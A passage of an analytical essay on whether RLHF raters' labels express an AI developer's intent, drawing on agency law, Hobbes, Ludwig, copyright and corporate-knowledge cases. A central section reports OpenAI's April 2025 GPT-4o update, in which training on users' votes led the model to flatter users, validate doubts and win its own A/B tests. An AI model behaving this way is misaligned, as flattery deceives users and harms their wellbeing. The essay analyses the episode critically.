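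Click Media was different because AC Referral was its agent. But Kristensen had no evidence that Click Media knew about the unlawful messages or knew of facts that would have led a reasonable person to investigate. He pointed out that the contract mentioned text messages and required AC Referral to obey the law. Ikuta replied that text advertising was common and not a "red flag". Click Media contacted AC Referral about allegedly unlawful messages in 2012 and 2013, after the period the lawsuit covered.

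A freelancer who labels data for a vendor without knowing which developer will use it resembles AC Referral. The comparison is imperfect because a vendor that has agreed to label on a developer's behalf can make its freelancers subagents, a possibility Ikuta did not discuss. The freelancer's ignorance of the developer's name would not rule out ratification. According to DeMott, the Restatement allows a principal to ratify even if the agent kept the principal's existence secret.

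The ruling on Click Media is more instructive for developers. AC Referral presumably knew how it was sending its messages, but the court asked what Click Media itself knew. If an agent's knowledge of its own act were enough, the knowledge requirement would rule out almost nothing, because agents usually know what they have done. A rater's awareness of having chosen the ethical questions therefore can't count as the knowledge the developer needs to ratify that choice.

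A developer that checks its labels may be in a different position. In *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds, Inc.* (2019), the Ninth Circuit allowed a similar claim to proceed against a student-loan company whose debt collectors had allegedly made unlawful calls. According to the National Law Review, the company had audited the collectors. The judges thought a reasonable jury could find that it had accepted loan payments while knowing some of the calls might be illegal.

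The issue in *Henderson* was whether the company had ratified the collectors' calling *practices*, which helps the defender because it suggests that a developer could accept a pattern in its raters' work without reading every label. If OpenAI's 2020 researchers, for instance, chose to keep labels that they knew favored longer summaries, they accepted that preference. But a developer that accepts a general preference for length has not decided that the longer summary is better in each case. Liability also did not depend on what either company wanted. Click Media's contract required lawful messages, and the loan company could have lost even if it had preferred every call to be legal.

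### One label under three sets of guidelines

Suppose a developer instructs raters in its guidelines to prefer replies that raise ethical concerns when a user wants to sell tobacco, and a rater picks the ethical questions over the tobacco business plan. The rater has express authority. The label probably matches the developer's intent, because the developer considered this kind of request when it wrote the rule. But, as with the Model Spec, the label adds nothing to the guidelines. Under a more general rule, such as "raise ethical concerns about harmful products", the match would be less certain, as it was with InstructGPT's instruction to reward humility.

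Suppose the guidelines tell raters to choose the more helpful reply unless it is much more harmful, and do not mention tobacco. The rater thinks helping to sell cigarettes is much more harmful and picks the questions. This is a reasonable decision about something the task requires, so the rater has authority. A second rater sees the same pair, thinks the difference in harm is small, and picks the plan. That rater has authority too. If every authorized label counted as the developer's view of the case, the developer would prefer each reply to the other. So authority isn't enough to make a label the developer's case-level intent.

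Finally, suppose the guidelines reproduce OpenAI's published verdict in favor of the business plan. A rater who has read them and still picks the questions has no actual authority and breaches the duty to follow instructions. If the developer never looks at the label, it lacks the knowledge normally needed to ratify the rater's choice. A court might still hold the developer responsible because it knowingly took the risk, or under the separate rules on employers' liability. In either case, the label would contradict the only view of the case the developer had expressed.

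If a reviewer does notice the forbidden label and the developer decides to keep it, this is ratification in the full sense. The developer may have changed its mind about tobacco, or it may only have decided that removing the label wasn't worth the trouble. DeMott points out that principals sometimes ratify to avoid a greater loss. In an illustration based on a California case of 1907, an agent lends out the principal's money without permission and the borrower becomes insolvent. The principal files a claim in the bankruptcy to recover what it can. To file, it has to treat the loan as its own, although it never approved of it. It can still hold the agent liable.

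### Hobbes on authors and actors

Thomas Hobbes gave a classic philosophical account of how one person's act can be another's in chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651), *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*. He called the person who speaks or acts for someone else the "actor", and the person who "owns" those words and actions the "author". An agreement the actor makes with the author's authority binds the author as if the author had made it personally, as far as the actor's commission extends, "but no further".

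Hobbes compared the author of an act to the owner of goods. An owner has a right to a thing, and an author has a right to do an act and can let someone else exercise that right. The comparison suits the entitlement and responsibility readings, since people can own things they did not make and be liable for what those things do. It offers less support to the intent reading, since owning a library doesn't mean holding the opinions in its books.

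Hobbes wrote that people who give a representative authority "without stint" own everything the representative does, but that people who set limits own only what they commissioned. By that rule, the tobacco label that breaks the guidelines would belong to the rater alone, while Anthropic's instruction to interpret "harmless" freely came closer to granting unlimited authority. Hobbes also warned that anyone who makes an agreement with a representative without knowing the representative's authority does so at their own risk. An outsider takes a similar risk by treating labels as the developer's word without having seen the guidelines.

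In one passage, Hobbes makes authorship depend on the represented person's own judgment. A guardian can act for a child or for someone who has lost the use of reason, but that person becomes the author of the guardian's acts only if they judge those acts reasonable once they have the use of reason. This is close to case-level intent, but it is a special case, because Hobbes does not require competent adults to review their representatives' acts before being bound by them.

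### Ludwig on proxy agency

Kirk Ludwig, a philosopher of collective action, published an account of what he calls proxy agency in 2014. In a shorter treatment, *Proxy Agency* (2017), he defines it as one agent's act counting, under the right conditions, as another agent's having done something. For example, a company makes an announcement when its spokesperson makes a statement in the right setting, and it files for bankruptcy when its lawyers file the papers.

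On this account, a spokesperson has a special status because the people involved accept a rule that gives the spokesperson's words a certain function. If the same person said the same sentence at dinner, it would not be an announcement. *Proxy Responsibility* (Garcia-Godinez, 2026) builds on this account and attributes to Ludwig the further condition that third parties must be able to recognize who holds which role and what the proxy's act counts as. Raters don't easily meet this condition, because they are usually anonymous and no established practice treats a rater's click as an announcement of the developer's opinion of a reply.

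A spokesperson or a bankruptcy lawyer also usually carries out a decision the company has already made, while a rater has to make a judgment. But another of Ludwig's examples is more promising for the delegation argument. When the United States Senate ratifies a treaty, the United States has entered into it. The senators make up their own minds, and their vote doesn't have to match an opinion the country already held. A defender could argue that a company likewise has no mind apart from the people who fill its roles, so if it gives raters the role of deciding which reply is better, their decision is the company's view.

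This is the best philosophical case for the intent reading, but it requires more than developers have set up. The Senate has a procedure that turns a hundred opinions into one result. Hobbes similarly wrote that if a representative consists of many people, the voice of the majority must count as the voice of them all. OpenAI's 2020 project usually had no such procedure, since most comparisons got a single label, which could have gone either way for a post as divisive as the wedding-dress one. OpenAI also rejected its raters' judgments in 2019, which makes it hard to believe that the raters had the power to decide for the company.

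### Whether binding oneself is a way of intending

The main objection to using any of these theories for the delegation argument is that they explain why an act binds the principal, which it can do even when the principal would have judged differently. In the casebook, Paul hires Adam to auction his hand-painted figurines. Suppose Adam accepts a bid of $5 for one that Paul would rather have kept at that price. Paul has still sold the figurine, because Adam had authority to accept bids, but the sale is no evidence that Paul thought $5 was a good price. The rule is useful partly because bidders couldn't rely on an auctioneer whose sales bound the owner only when the owner agreed with them.

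The defender can reply that binding oneself in advance is a way of intending. Paul could have set a minimum price, but he sent his figurines to auction without one, intending to sell them for whatever they fetched. He therefore intended this sale, even though he didn't know the price. Garcia-Godinez gives this some support by arguing that the principal and the proxy both intend the authorized action, although the principal may not intend the specific way the proxy carries it out. Likewise, a developer that commits itself to its raters' choices could intend its model to follow them, whatever they turn out to be.

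This reply is right about Paul's intention to sell. But it doesn't show that Paul shares Adam's opinion of the price, because people can commit in advance to an act much more easily than to a judgment. The developer can commit to training on a rater's judgment without sharing it. In Garcia-Godinez's terms, the authorized action is labeling the pair, and choosing the ethical questions is the specific way the rater does it. The resulting intention is only a deferring intent, and the delegation argument needs more than that.

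Developers also probably don't bind themselves to their raters' decisions. Once the auction ends, Paul owes the figurine to the winning bidder. A developer has no such obligation to use a label, and can discard it if it dislikes the result. A developer that had promised, perhaps to the public, to follow its raters' choices even when it disagreed with them would have a stronger claim to have adopted their decisions. But a developer that keeps the power to overrule its raters merely plans to use their labels for as long as it is satisfied with them.

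The reply works best where the guidelines leave the choice to the rater and the developer would accept either result. In such cases the developer intends both responses to be acceptable, but a single label favors one of them. The reward model would match that intention by scoring them equally only if it learned from raters who split evenly.

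## The April 2025 GPT-4o update: user feedback adopted, then disowned

In April 2025, OpenAI used its power to overrule users' judgments when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, days after releasing it. It had trained the update partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ordinary users gave to replies. OpenAI had not told these users what to look for or picked them for their judgment. Of the three grounds in the delegation argument, only ratification is left, so the users' judgments could become OpenAI's only if OpenAI accepted them.

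The delegation argument would probably fail under agency law, because a user who clicks thumbs-up isn't acting in OpenAI's name. But in a looser, everyday sense, a company adopts an opinion when it hears it and acts on it. The argument could rely on that sense, provided it is clear what OpenAI adopted.

### How the update reached users

OpenAI published two accounts of the episode. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on April 29, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) criticized it as "relatively thin". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on May 2 with much more detail about how the company trains and approves its models.

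OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. For each, its engineers tested many small changes separately and combined them into one model. They trained the model with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety, adherence to the Model Spec and popularity with users. OpenAI sets the weight of each signal. In the April update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with changes to the model's memory of past chats and fresher training data.

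The finished model did well in offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared datasets before any user sees it. It also did well in A/B tests, in which OpenAI gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with other users'. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that the company tested several candidates this way. Users preferred the replies of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

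These results were less independent of the training than they looked. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and the new reward signal had trained the model to win thumbs-up votes. A model that had learned to do this by flattery would also do well in the tests.

Experienced staff also spend time talking to each new model before a launch, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some of them thought this model felt slightly off. Its test results were good, however, and OpenAI chose to launch it despite these concerns because the users who had tried it liked it. The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the update had improved the model's "intelligence and personality".

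Users soon complained of absurd flattery. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. According to OpenAI, the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. It began restoring an earlier version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

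### What OpenAI knows about the cause

OpenAI reports as fact that it added a reward signal based on user feedback, had no test for sycophancy among its release checks, and launched the update despite its testers' doubts. It is more tentative about why the model flattered people. Its "early assessment" was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may together have made the model sycophantic. It believed these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favors agreeable replies, so OpenAI thought it had "likely" made the shift larger. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some conversations but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

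A simple model shows how harmless changes could add up in this way. Suppose that a user asks about the soggy cereal cafe, and the primary signal scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one. The signal based on votes scores the flattering reply 2 points above the candid one. If the votes have weight w and the primary signal has the remaining weight, 1 − w, then

candid reply's lead = (1 − w) × 1 − w × 2 = 1 − 3w.

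Training favors candor as long as w, the effective weight of users' approval, is below one third. If w starts at zero and three changes each raise it by 0.12, any one of them alone leaves the candid reply ahead by 0.64 points, but all three together raise w to 0.36 and put the flattering reply ahead by 0.08. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its weights, but they fit its account that the changes passed their tests individually and failed in combination.

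Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a more definite explanation. They report that OpenAI's teams examined what went into HH and found that they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. This is plausible, and the teams may have learned more after the May account. OpenAI could have tested the explanation directly by retraining the same model without the new signal, but it does not report doing so. The votes are therefore the most likely cause, though the other changes may have caused much of the problem.

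### What OpenAI accepted at release

When it released the model, OpenAI could have accepted the individual votes, its own rule for using them, or the behavior that resulted from training.

OpenAI is unlikely to have accepted each vote as its own judgment. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and users who click the same button can mean different things by it. A thumbs-up on a reply about the cafe could mean that the user found it encouraging, or funny. Users also disagree, so OpenAI could not consistently adopt every vote. OpenAI also wrote about the votes as signs it had to interpret, explaining that a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. This fits Coyne's evidence model much better than the extension model.

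OpenAI did write in its April account that it teaches its models to apply the principles in the Model Spec by incorporating signals such as users' votes. This would support the delegation argument if users were applying those principles when they voted, because their votes would then extend OpenAI's judgment to new cases. But nobody had asked users to apply the Spec, and presumably few had read it. Users who rewarded flattery were therefore not misapplying OpenAI's rule against it, since they weren't trying to apply it.

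OpenAI did accept the rule for using the votes. Its engineers turned them into a reward signal and tested the change before including it. OpenAI made this decision itself, so it doesn't need to ratify it. The decision also influenced the outcome more than any user did. In the cafe example, the same votes produce a candid model when the weight w is 0.2 and a flattering one when it is 0.4. OpenAI set that weight, so even a faithful record of what users liked would not determine how the model should answer.

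It is harder to say whether OpenAI accepted the model's behavior. A company that releases a model to everyone accepts it as fit for use, and OpenAI's staff had talked to this one at length. But they had not seen the conversations that hundreds of millions of people would have with it. Whether OpenAI accepted the flattery in particular depends on what it knew about that trait when it decided to launch.

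### A change of mind or a discovery

On one reading, OpenAI adopted the users' feedback as its own when it released the model, then changed its mind when it rolled the model back. Several facts support this reading. OpenAI picked HH over other candidates and launched it because users liked it, and Altman publicly praised its personality. The company had also been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and its own testers had given it a reason to look again.

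OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers worried more about tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH had felt off to the team. According to their article, HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The article places this before the launch but gives no date. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. If the employees are right, though, some people at OpenAI had recognized the sycophancy before the decision to launch.

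On the other reading, OpenAI did not know that the update had made the model sycophantic and so never adopted that effect. In law, ratification normally requires knowledge of the material facts. OpenAI had no release test that would have measured sycophancy, and its offline tests of behavior generally looked good. The company reversed its decision within three days of completing the rollout, as soon as it saw how the model behaved in wide use.

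The Model Spec is better evidence for this reading than the speed of the reversal. OpenAI had identified sycophancy as something ChatGPT should avoid before it released HH. Its stated policy was against flattery throughout, so the rollback doesn't look like a change of mind. OpenAI's staff would probably have said the cafe reply was unacceptable if someone had shown it to them in early April. OpenAI's case-level intent was therefore probably against the reply all along.

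A defender of the delegation argument can object that conduct is better evidence of what a company wants than its published principles. OpenAI had a document against flattery, but it still released a model that users kept returning to. The rollback also supports this objection. OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, though Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) also quotes him saying that they had some very good parts. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of the updates he meant. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in math, science and coding.

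OpenAI knowingly offered a somewhat sycophantic model, but that model was GG, not HH. This is strong evidence that OpenAI accepted the trait but weak evidence that it approved of it, since Altman had just called the trait annoying and promised to fix it.

The two readings conflict less if one applies to OpenAI's reliance on users' votes and the other to the model's flattery. OpenAI knowingly chose how much to rely on votes and later changed its mind, saying in an August 2025 statement that it had since "changed how we use feedback". It probably never changed its mind about flattery, but discovered that the model flattered users, or at least how much.

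OpenAI is responsible for the update because it released it. It chose the reward signal, overrode its testers and later called the launch "the wrong call" without blaming the users whose votes it had used. Ignorance would be a poor excuse, because the testers had given OpenAI a reason to investigate. The second reading is more accurate about OpenAI's intent. A system that inferred OpenAI's wishes from the votes would have concluded that the company wanted ChatGPT to flatter people, contrary to OpenAI's own policy. In 2019, the judgments of OpenAI's paid raters had also differed from what its researchers wanted, even though those raters, unlike ChatGPT's users, had instructions from the company.

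Another possible defense of counting the votes as OpenAI's intent is that OpenAI always meant to defer to its users but measured their wishes badly. It said in April that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Users' complaints also prompted the rollback, so OpenAI could be said to have deferred first to their votes and then to their complaints. This account is partly right, but OpenAI also objected to the flattery because of risks to mental health and of emotional over-reliance, and those objections would stand even if the users concerned stayed satisfied for years. And if the aim is long-term satisfaction, a vote cast seconds after reading a reply is only fallible evidence of it.

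### Approving behavior instead of votes

As part of its reforms, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve model behavior for each launch. It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was testers' impressions and A/B tests looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to the release process, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

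A launch under these rules is better evidence of what OpenAI wants. If its staff have measured how often a model flatters people and then approve it, they have knowingly accepted that level of flattery. But they could approve the model without having any view on the votes that shaped it.

OpenAI kept responding to user feedback. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users found the new model cold. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying users and, in October, announced a version of ChatGPT that could have more of the qualities people had liked in GPT-4o. A spokesperson argued in Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) that warmth and sycophancy come from different behaviors, which OpenAI can train and test independently. If so, the company can accept users' preference for a friendly chatbot while rejecting their preference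 for an agreeable one. A thumbs-up doesn't distinguish between the two, so OpenAI has to do so itself.

In early December, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". According to Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, these signals include one-click feedback from users, as opposed to professionals' evaluations of replies. They report that relying on such feedback had greatly increased daily use, and that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst of its effects. OpenAI was therefore adopting much the same rule a second time, knowing what had happened the first time. If a later model trained on users' votes flattered them, OpenAI could still say it hadn't wanted this, but it would have known the risk.

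OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o. *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model* (Schechner, 2026) describes a user who cried on learning of the plan to retire it. OpenAI says that GPT-5 cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026. The company also faces at least 13 lawsuits over harm that GPT-4o allegedly caused. The lawsuits concern the model in general, not only the short-lived April 2025 update.

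## Employees and contractors: whose work and whose knowledge belong to a company

The users whose votes shaped GPT-4o never worked for OpenAI, but paid raters do work for someone. Under the law, a company may have to pay for harm a worker causes, own what the worker makes, or be treated as knowing what the worker knows. Each depends on a different test, so a company can own a worker's product without being liable for accidents the worker causes, or be liable for accidents it didn't know about.

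### Liability for what workers do

An employer generally has to pay for harm that employees wrongfully cause within the scope of their employment, roughly while doing the work it hired them to do. It can owe damages even for conduct it had forbidden. The usual justifications are that the employer profits from the work, can take precautions and buy insurance, and probably has more money than the employee. These reasons apply even if the employer didn't want the harm.

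This liability usually doesn't extend to the acts of independent contractors, who run their own business and sell a result. A homeowner isn't normally liable if a plumber knocks down a cyclist on the way to fix the sink. Exceptions include cases where the homeowner carelessly picked someone incompetent or had a legal duty that can't be passed on to a contractor.

Suppose a rater writes a sample answer about bread and copies two pages from a cookbook, infringing its copyright. If the rater is the developer's employee, the developer is probably liable for the copying. If the rater is a freelancer, the developer probably isn't liable as an employer. But if the developer then publishes the answer, or releases a model that recites it, the cookbook's author can complain about the developer's own actions.

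Most harm from rating would reach people through the model, since a label injures nobody until a developer trains a model on it and lets people use that model. A user who took a dangerous dose of a drug on a chatbot's advice would sue over the chatbot, and whether the rater who preferred that advice was an employee would matter little. The developer's responsibility for its model therefore depends much less on the raters' legal status than the comparison with employers suggests.

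### Ownership of commissioned work

Under American copyright law, the author of a work is normally the person who creates it, but the employer or other hiring party is treated as the author of a "work made for hire". In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), the Supreme Court interpreted this phrase more narrowly than it sounds, so it does not cover everything someone makes for pay.

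In 1985 the Community for Creative Non-Violence (CCNV), a Washington group that campaigned against homelessness, wanted a sculpture of a modern Nativity, with a homeless family on a steam grate in place of the Holy Family. Its members came up with the scene and the title, *Third World America*. James Earl Reid, a Baltimore sculptor, agreed to make the figures. He donated his labor, and CCNV agreed to pay up to $15,000 in costs.

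CCNV influenced the details too. Reid first sketched the mother sitting and the father standing. Mitch Snyder, a member of the group, took him to see people living on the streets and pointed out that they tended to lie on the grates to keep warm. After that, Reid drew only reclining figures. He proposed suitcases or shopping bags for the family's belongings, but CCNV insisted on a shopping cart. Reid and CCNV had no written contract and had never discussed copyright. When they disagreed about whether the statue was sturdy enough to go on tour, each side tried to register the copyright.

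The trial court sided with CCNV because its members had directed Reid closely enough that he produced "what they, not he, wanted". The Supreme Court agreed that CCNV had made sure the sculpture met its specifications, but held that Reid was an independent contractor and that the sculpture was not a work made for hire. It rejected a test that would make a hiring party the author whenever it had the right to control the product. Anyone who commissions a work can specify what they want, so that test would have overridden the separate, stricter rule Congress wrote for commissioned works. The court also rejected a test based on how much control the hiring party actually used, partly because nobody could then be sure who owned a work until it was nearly finished.

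Instead, courts must decide whether the hired person is an employee under agency law. They start with the hiring party's right to control the "manner and means" of the work, then consider a dozen other factors, such as who supplies the tools, where the work happens, how long the relationship lasts and who pays for benefits. No single factor is decisive. Reid was a skilled sculptor who used his own tools in his own studio and set his own hours. He worked for CCNV for less than two months, and the group had no right to assign him further projects.

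For the delegation argument, Reid's sculpture is the opposite case from the tobacco label. CCNV got the sculpture it wanted but still didn't count as its author, while a developer can own a label that contradicts what it wants. (CCNV and Reid might have been joint authors, a question the appeals court had sent back to the trial court.) A match with the hiring party's wishes is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for ownership.

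These factors would give different results for different raters. OpenAI closely supervised its 2020 summarization raters and paid them by the hour, and both facts point towards employment. OpenAI called them contractors, but courts look at the whole relationship, not only at what the parties call it. A freelancer who picks up a few tasks on a website, working at home and at any hour, looks more like Reid.

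### What a labeling contract transfers

Many labels may have no copyright to own. The Supreme Court described an author as someone who turns an idea into a fixed, tangible expression. A click that marks the ethical questions as better than the business plan contains hardly any expression. Longer texts by raters, such as the example answers they wrote for InstructGPT, are more likely to qualify for copyright.

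An independent contractor's text can still be a work made for hire if both sides sign an agreement saying so and the text falls into one of nine categories. The categories include translations, tests, instructional texts and "answer material for a test". A lawyer might try to fit a rater's example answer into one of these, though Congress presumably wasn't thinking of training language models when it referred to instruction.

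Labeling platforms simply have workers sign over their rights. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where Anthropic recruited some of its 2022 raters, does this in its participation agreement. The agreement treats a worker's output as a work made for hire for the requester, the customer who posted the task. If the law doesn't give the requester the rights on that basis, the worker assigns them to the requester. The assignment is useful because, under CCNV v. Reid, calling freelance work a work made for hire doesn't always make it one.

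A clause like this gives strong support to the entitlement reading, but does nothing for the intent reading.

### Whose knowledge counts as a company's

States of mind seem closer to what the delegation argument needs. Some laws apply only to someone who knew or intended something, so a court may have to decide whether a company did. British courts long looked for a person who was the company's "directing mind and will", a phrase Viscount Haldane had used in a case about cargo lost from a ship. A lecture published by Lincoln's Inn (2018), a London society of barristers, credits Lord Hoffmann with ending the phrase's canonical status in *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995). The Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's final court of appeal, decided that case.

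Meridian managed investments in Hong Kong. In 1990 its chief investment officer, Koo, and a senior portfolio manager, Ng, joined a scheme to take over a New Zealand company that had plenty of cash. They used money under Meridian's management to buy 49 percent of the target's shares for NZ$18.2 million, and the group planned to repay Meridian from the target's funds. The target's independent directors stopped the plan. New Zealand law required anyone who knew they had become a substantial shareholder to give notice, and Meridian had not done so. Its board and managing director knew nothing about the shares.

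New Zealand's Court of Appeal held that Meridian knew, because Koo was its directing mind and will. The Privy Council reached the same result without needing that description. It held that the disclosure law was meant to cover the knowledge of the person who had bought the shares with the company's authority. If only the board's knowledge counted, a company could avoid giving notice as long as nobody told its directors what it had bought.

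According to Lord Hoffmann, whether an employee's knowledge or intent counts as the company's depends on which law is being applied. He gave the example of a driver who has the company's authority to drive a lorry and kills someone by driving recklessly. The company may well have to pay damages, but the driver's authority doesn't by itself make the company guilty of manslaughter.

He also wrote that there is no such thing as a company "as such", only rules about whose acts and thoughts count as the company's. A defender of the delegation argument can use this to argue that if there is no corporate mind behind the rules, raters can't misrepresent it, and a developer could adopt a rule that its raters' judgments count as its own.

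But under Lord Hoffmann's approach, the rule has to suit its purpose. Suppose a law required developers to report any model that they know gives instructions for making explosives. A rater's knowledge might well count under that law, since otherwise a developer could avoid reporting by never asking raters what they had seen. The delegation argument, by contrast, is meant to establish what an AI system's designers intended so that the system can act accordingly. For that purpose, the judgments that count are those of the people who decide how the model should behave, such as the OpenAI staff who approve the Model Spec. If raters' judgments counted instead, OpenAI would have intended its 2019 model to copy, and the researchers who objected would have been wrong about what their company wanted.

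### Adding up what employees know

A company can also count as knowing something that no single employee knows. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, James McDonough handed a teller at a branch of the Bank of New England between two and four checks at once, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. Banks had to report cash withdrawals above that amount. The bank reported none of the 31 withdrawals until it received a subpoena in 1985, and a jury later convicted it of 31 felonies.

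In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a jury instruction that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew in the course of their work. If one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The bank had objected that a jury could then convict it merely for poor internal communication. The court reasoned that large companies divide up tasks and the knowledge needed for them, so they shouldn't be able to plead ignorance just because no single employee knew everything.

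The jury also had to find that the bank broke the law willfully, and the judge did not let it combine what different employees intended. It had to find that a particular employee had acted willfully, or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties, a fault in how the company ran itself. A former teller testified that a head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to report one because McDonough was "a good customer". The First Circuit therefore pooled only the employees' knowledge, even though people usually cite this case for pooling employees' minds.

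The difference matters most in fraud cases, because fraud requires an intent to deceive or something close to it. Investors in INSpire, which sold software and services to insurers, claimed that its executives had praised the software in public despite critical flaws. In *Southland Securities Corporation v. INSpire Insurance Solutions Inc* (2004), the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, had to decide whose state of mind would make a statement by the company fraudulent. It looked to the officials who made, ordered or approved the statement or supplied material for it, and said the collective knowledge of all the company's employees wasn't enough.

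Suppose a sales director tells investors that a product works, and believes it, while an engineer who never sees the statement knows that the product fails. Neither has lied, and combining the director's statement with the engineer's knowledge doesn't produce a lie. The Fifth Circuit quoted an earlier ruling that a company can have a particular state of mind only when a single individual has it, even if the company counts as having its employees' collective knowledge.

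Courts and lawyers disagree about how strictly to require that the person who makes a misleading statement for a company also be the one who intends to deceive. A chief executive might learn that the publicity department is about to mislead investors unknowingly, and deliberately do nothing. The executive would have made no statement, and the publicists would have had no intent to deceive. Under a strict requirement, companies could avoid liability by keeping the people who speak separate from those who intend the deception.

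This dispute came before the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, in a Teamsters pension fund's lawsuit over bonds backed by mobile-home loans. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, argued against pooled intent, or "collective scienter", in a brief posted online as *Teamsters Local 445 v. Dynex Capital* (2017). It warned of abusive demands for documents and argued that rogue or low-level employees could harm a company and its shareholders twice. It also said that seven other federal appeals courts supported its position.

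The Second Circuit decided the case for the company in 2008, but it said investors don't always have to name the guilty individual. They can instead describe facts that strongly suggest an intent to deceive by someone whose intent counts as the company's. The court borrowed an example in which General Motors announces that it sold a million SUVs in a year when it sold none. Investors wouldn't know who was responsible, but someone senior enough to know the truth must have approved the announcement. This approach makes intent easier to prove, but it still requires that an actual person had that intent.

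The same reasoning could sometimes help the delegation argument. If a million labels all favored replies in Spanish, it would be reasonable to infer that someone at the developer had chosen Spanish, even without knowing who. A strong pattern can still mislead, as the 2019 raters' preference for copied summaries would have.

### Forty raters who disagree

Suppose a developer shows the tobacco pair to forty raters, about as many as worked on InstructGPT, and one of them notices that the business plan misstates the law on cigarette advertising. If a court pooled the raters' knowledge, it would treat the developer as knowing about the mistake even if the other 39 had missed it. Facts that different people know can all be true together, so a court could combine what the raters know even if they disagree.

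The raters' preferences are harder to combine. If 24 raters prefer the plan and 16 prefer the ethical questions, their views contradict each other, so the developer needs a rule for turning forty choices into one result. A majority vote selects the plan. A reward model that fits the choices exactly scores the plan only about 0.4 points higher. The developer might instead give more weight to the raters it trusts most. The choice of rule is the developer's own, and it could change the result.

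Pooling can even produce a conclusion that none of the raters accepts. Take the rule from InstructGPT's final evaluation, under which a less harmless output could win only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less harmless and not for a high-stakes task. Suppose every rater thinks the plan meets two of these conditions, but they disagree about which one it fails:

| Number of raters | Much more helpful? | Only slightly less harmless? | Not high-stakes? | Choice |
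|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | No | Yes | Yes | Ethical questions |
| 13 | Yes | No | Yes | Ethical questions |
| 13 | Yes | Yes | No | Ethical questions |
| Majority | Yes, by 26 to 14 | Yes, by 27 to 13 | Yes, by 27 to 13 | Ethical questions, by 40 to 0 |

All forty raters choose the ethical questions. Yet for each condition, a clear majority thinks the plan meets it, so a developer that collected answers on each condition separately and then applied its own rule would choose the plan. Philosophers call this problem the discursive dilemma. The developer would be combining different raters' answers, much as the judge in the bank's case told the jury to combine different people's knowledge, and would reach a judgment that no single rater had made.

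Developers face this choice if they follow Coyne's recommendation to split annotation into separate dimensions instead of asking for one overall verdict. Different dimensions call for different raters. A pharmacologist might check a dosage, for example, while a representative group of people judges whether a joke is offensive. This is a sensible way to get better evidence, but Coyne acknowledges that it leaves open how to combine the results when they conflict.

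The developer might agree with either result. If it accepts the majority's answer on each condition, its rule commits it to the plan, and all forty labels contradict its intent. If it thinks the forty raters sensed a problem with the plan that the rule doesn't capture, it may side with them and revise the rule. Someone at the company has to think about the case to find out which result it agrees with, because neither way of counting the raters' answers reveals an opinion the company already had.

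### Denying control while claiming the judgments

Developers have reasons to avoid being treated as their raters' employer. Many of the people who rate answers from Google's Gemini chatbot and the AI summaries in its search results work for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company, or for its subcontractors. In September 2025, Wired reported that GlobalLogic had laid off more than 200 of these raters amid a dispute over pay and working conditions. Two workers filed complaints with the National Labor Relations Board, the American agency that oversees union rights, claiming that they had lost their jobs unfairly. Google responded that GlobalLogic or its subcontractors employed the raters and were responsible for their working conditions.

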